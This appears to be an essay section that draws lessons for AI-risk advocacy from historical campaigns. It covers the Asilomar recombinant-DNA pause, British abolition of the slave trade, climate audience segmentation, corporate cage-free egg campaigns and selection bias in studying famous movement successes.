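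Few cases show insiders restraining themselves so directly, and the conditions were unusually good. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money, so a funder could enforce the rules. The pause also lasted only about seven months. Looking back in *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that scientists had to act while public institutions still did most of the research, because once company scientists dominated a field it would be too late. Company scientists already dominate AI research, so by his standard it is very late to act.

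Critics objected that the biologists had left the public out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement much easier, but it meant that the scientists at a meeting about laboratory safety defined the issue for everyone else.

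In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. A university city is a favourable place to try this, but the result is evidence against the fear that the public would simply have banned the work.

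It is also hard to say what the pause achieved. The feared accidents never happened, and the institutes relaxed their rules within a few years as evidence of safety built up. The precautions may have worked, or there may never have been much danger. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can coordinate, but it does little to show that the pause averted a disaster.

### The campaign against the British slave trade

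The British campaign against the slave trade started with a religious minority, the Quakers, and worked outwards. Quakers had a national network of meetings, printers and merchants, and they petitioned Parliament in 1783, with little effect. Their refusal to swear oaths kept them out of Parliament, so they needed other people to speak for them. The committee they helped to found in London in 1787 had nine Quakers and three Anglicans. One of the Anglicans, Thomas Clarkson, travelled the country collecting evidence. William Wilberforce MP put the case in the House of Commons. The committee chose to attack the trade in slaves and leave slavery itself for later, because Parliament clearly had the power to regulate shipping.

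Former participants in the slave trade supplied facts that outsiders did not have. Most Britons never saw the trade, and its defenders described the ships as comfortable. Alexander Falconbridge, who had sailed on four slaving voyages as a surgeon, published an account of the holds in 1788 and later testified to a Commons committee. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who had become a well-known clergyman, published a confession the same year.

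Newton's example shows that insiders can be slow to change. He dated his religious conversion to 1748, commanded slave ships after it, and left the sea in 1754 because of illness. He did not condemn the trade in public until more than thirty years later. Other insiders never did. Robert Norris, a retired Liverpool slave captain, gave Clarkson information and then testified before Parliament for the traders. The campaign also relied on the trade's victims. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it.

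Meanwhile the committee's supporters were collecting petition signatures, with more than 10,000 from Manchester alone by early 1788. The Commons still rejected abolition in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. The next year it received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures and voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed. Then war with France made any mass movement look like revolution, and the campaign went quiet for more than a decade.

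The British campaign against the slave trade revived with a different argument for a different audience. In 1806 James Stephen, a maritime lawyer, helped to draft a bill that stopped British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers could present the bill as a way of hurting the enemy, and it ended a large part of the trade with little fuss. The Commons approved full abolition of the trade in 1807 by 283 votes to 16. Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire, with £20 million in compensation for the owners, until 1833, after another huge wave of petitions, a major revolt in Jamaica and a reform of the Commons.

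Historians still disagree about why abolition happened. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that the Caribbean sugar economy was declining and that Britain gave up slavery when it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable in 1807, and gave much more weight to popular pressure. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), stressed the loss of the American colonies, which made many Britons want to restore their country's moral reputation. The repentant slavers are secondary in all three explanations. They helped a campaign that others had organised, and their testimony had been in print for nearly twenty years when the trade ended.

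### Climate campaigners and the "Six Americas"

Climate researchers have used statistics to choose their audiences. In 2008 Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults and sorted them by their beliefs, worries, behaviour and policy preferences. They found six segments: the Alarmed (18%), Concerned (33%), Cautious (19%), Disengaged (12%), Doubtful (11%) and Dismissive (7%). Each segment calls for a different approach. The Alarmed want to know what to do, the Disengaged have hardly thought about the subject, and arguing with the Dismissive is mostly a waste of effort. The Seismic Foundation later did a similar segmentation for AI.

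The segments describe people well, but that does not prove that tailored messages work better. Whether tailoring helps depends on how much the best message differs between groups. In an invented example, two segments are the same size. Message A raises support by 4 points in one and 1 point in the other, and message B raises it by 3 points in both. The best single message is B, which gains 3 points on average. Giving each segment its own best message gains (4 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points. If the campaign puts a share *e* of each segment in the wrong group, the gain falls to

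½ × [(4 − e) + (3 − 2e)] = 3.5 − 1.5e

so once it misplaces more than a third of people, it would do better to send everyone message B.

Experiments have had mixed results. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021), ran online adverts for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were people conservatives might trust, such as a retired general and an evangelical climate scientist. The share of Republicans there who accepted that climate change was real and harmful rose by several percentage points. But the comparison group had not been exposed to the campaign, so the study shows that tailored adverts can work better than no adverts, but not whether they work better than ordinary ones.

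Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) found that presenting climate policy in terms of jobs, health or community did little to raise support, even among sceptics. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested tailored messages on two policies unrelated to climate and found that tailoring clearly helped on one. Matching messages to a single trait worked as well as matching them to several. If this holds for AI, an advocate may gain something from dividing the audience into a few groups, but very little from dividing it into twenty segments.

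### Animal advocates turn to companies

Animal advocates spent years trying to change what individuals eat, often by handing out leaflets, but the results were disappointing. A recent meta-analysis by Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined the most rigorous experiments on reducing meat consumption and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Longer contact, such as a class, may work better, but few members of the public will sit through one. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned more than 1,000 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and did not change in the second.

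Henry Spira had taken a different approach in 1980, when he campaigned to stop cosmetics companies from testing products in rabbits' eyes. He targeted Revlon because it was the market leader and sold an image of beauty. When private talks failed, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement asking how many rabbits Revlon blinded for beauty's sake. Within the year, Revlon agreed to put $750,000 into research on alternatives, and its competitors then contributed money too.

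From about 2015, several groups used the same method on eggs. They asked a restaurant chain or supermarket to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date, and threatened a public campaign if it refused. Each promise made the next one easier to get, because a company that agreed was no longer at a disadvantage to its rivals. Hundreds of companies signed up. The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from less than a tenth in 2014 to about two-fifths in 2024. Saulius Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns for laying hens and chickens raised for meat had together affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. "Affected" includes moving a hen from a cage to a barn that still has serious problems.

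The campaigns do not deserve all of the credit, since California and Massachusetts voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens and companies might have adapted to those laws without any campaign. Some companies also missed their deadlines or weakened their promises. Groups asking for better treatment of chickens raised for meat, which costs producers much more, have had far less success. An AI company that pauses could lose its lead, so if advocates copy this method, their results will probably be closer to those of the meat campaigns than the egg campaigns unless they can get every company to pause together.

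In McCarthy and Zald's terms, the groups stopped trying to convert bystanders and used the constituents they already had against a few targets. Those constituents had to be people acting on the animals' behalf, since hens cannot campaign for themselves. Insiders occasionally helped. In 2014 Craig Watts, who raised chickens for the poultry company Perdue, let campaigners film inside his sheds. But companies mostly gave in to outside pressure.

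### How far insiders mattered

Insiders mattered most at Asilomar, where the people who wanted the pause were the ones who had to observe it. The atomic scientists no longer controlled the bomb once they had built it. They had to persuade somebody else, and their success depended on whether that person had already made up their mind. The slave traders who changed sides had knowledge that the campaign needed but no power to stop the trade. In the animal campaigns, outsiders could get results with hardly any insiders.

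Warning executives in private has an especially poor record when a company's income is at stake. James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon did some good research and then spent years paying for public campaigns that cast doubt on the science. Black's warning was well informed and came from a trusted colleague, but nobody outside Exxon could use it to press the company.

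These movements also differ from AI-risk advocacy in what they could show people. By the time the atomic scientists went to Congress, everyone had heard of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly point out that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached an audience that had grown up with pictures of bombed cities. The abolitionists could describe a particular ship. A campaign against something that has not happened yet has less concrete evidence to show. The biologists were in that position, but they were talking mainly to people who could judge the danger for themselves.

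### Why famous successes mislead

People remember these cases largely because the movements achieved something, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 200 movements face powerful opponents, that half of them recruit insiders, and that insiders make no difference at all. If one movement in ten succeeds, there will be ten successes with insiders and ten without. Suppose also that a repentant insider makes a better story, so historians write about eight of the ten successes with insiders and only two of those without. Someone who reads the histories will find insiders in eight out of ten successes and may well conclude that recruiting insiders is the key to winning.

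A reader of Rani's study objected that Pugwash attracts attention because it seems to have worked. Rani answered that the aim was to see how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a fair reason to study a famous success, but it doesn't show how often to expect one. Trippenbach and colleagues, arguing for public campaigns, cite a figure with the same problem. They report that historians have credited nearly 300 American interest groups with changing policy since 1945, but an advocate cannot estimate the chance of success from that figure without knowing how many groups tried.

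For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson drew a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, rather than picking famous movements, so it included many that almost everyone has forgotten. About half won something they had asked for. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents did much worse than groups that wanted a concession from them. McCarthy and Zald note that it made little difference whether a group's supporters stood to benefit personally.

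Even a better sample did not settle what caused the successes. In 1980 Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's groups and argued that their organisation and tactics explained much less than Gamson had thought. Groups tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions, whatever they had done before. If Goldstone is right, some of the success that historians attribute to a well-chosen audience was due to timing.
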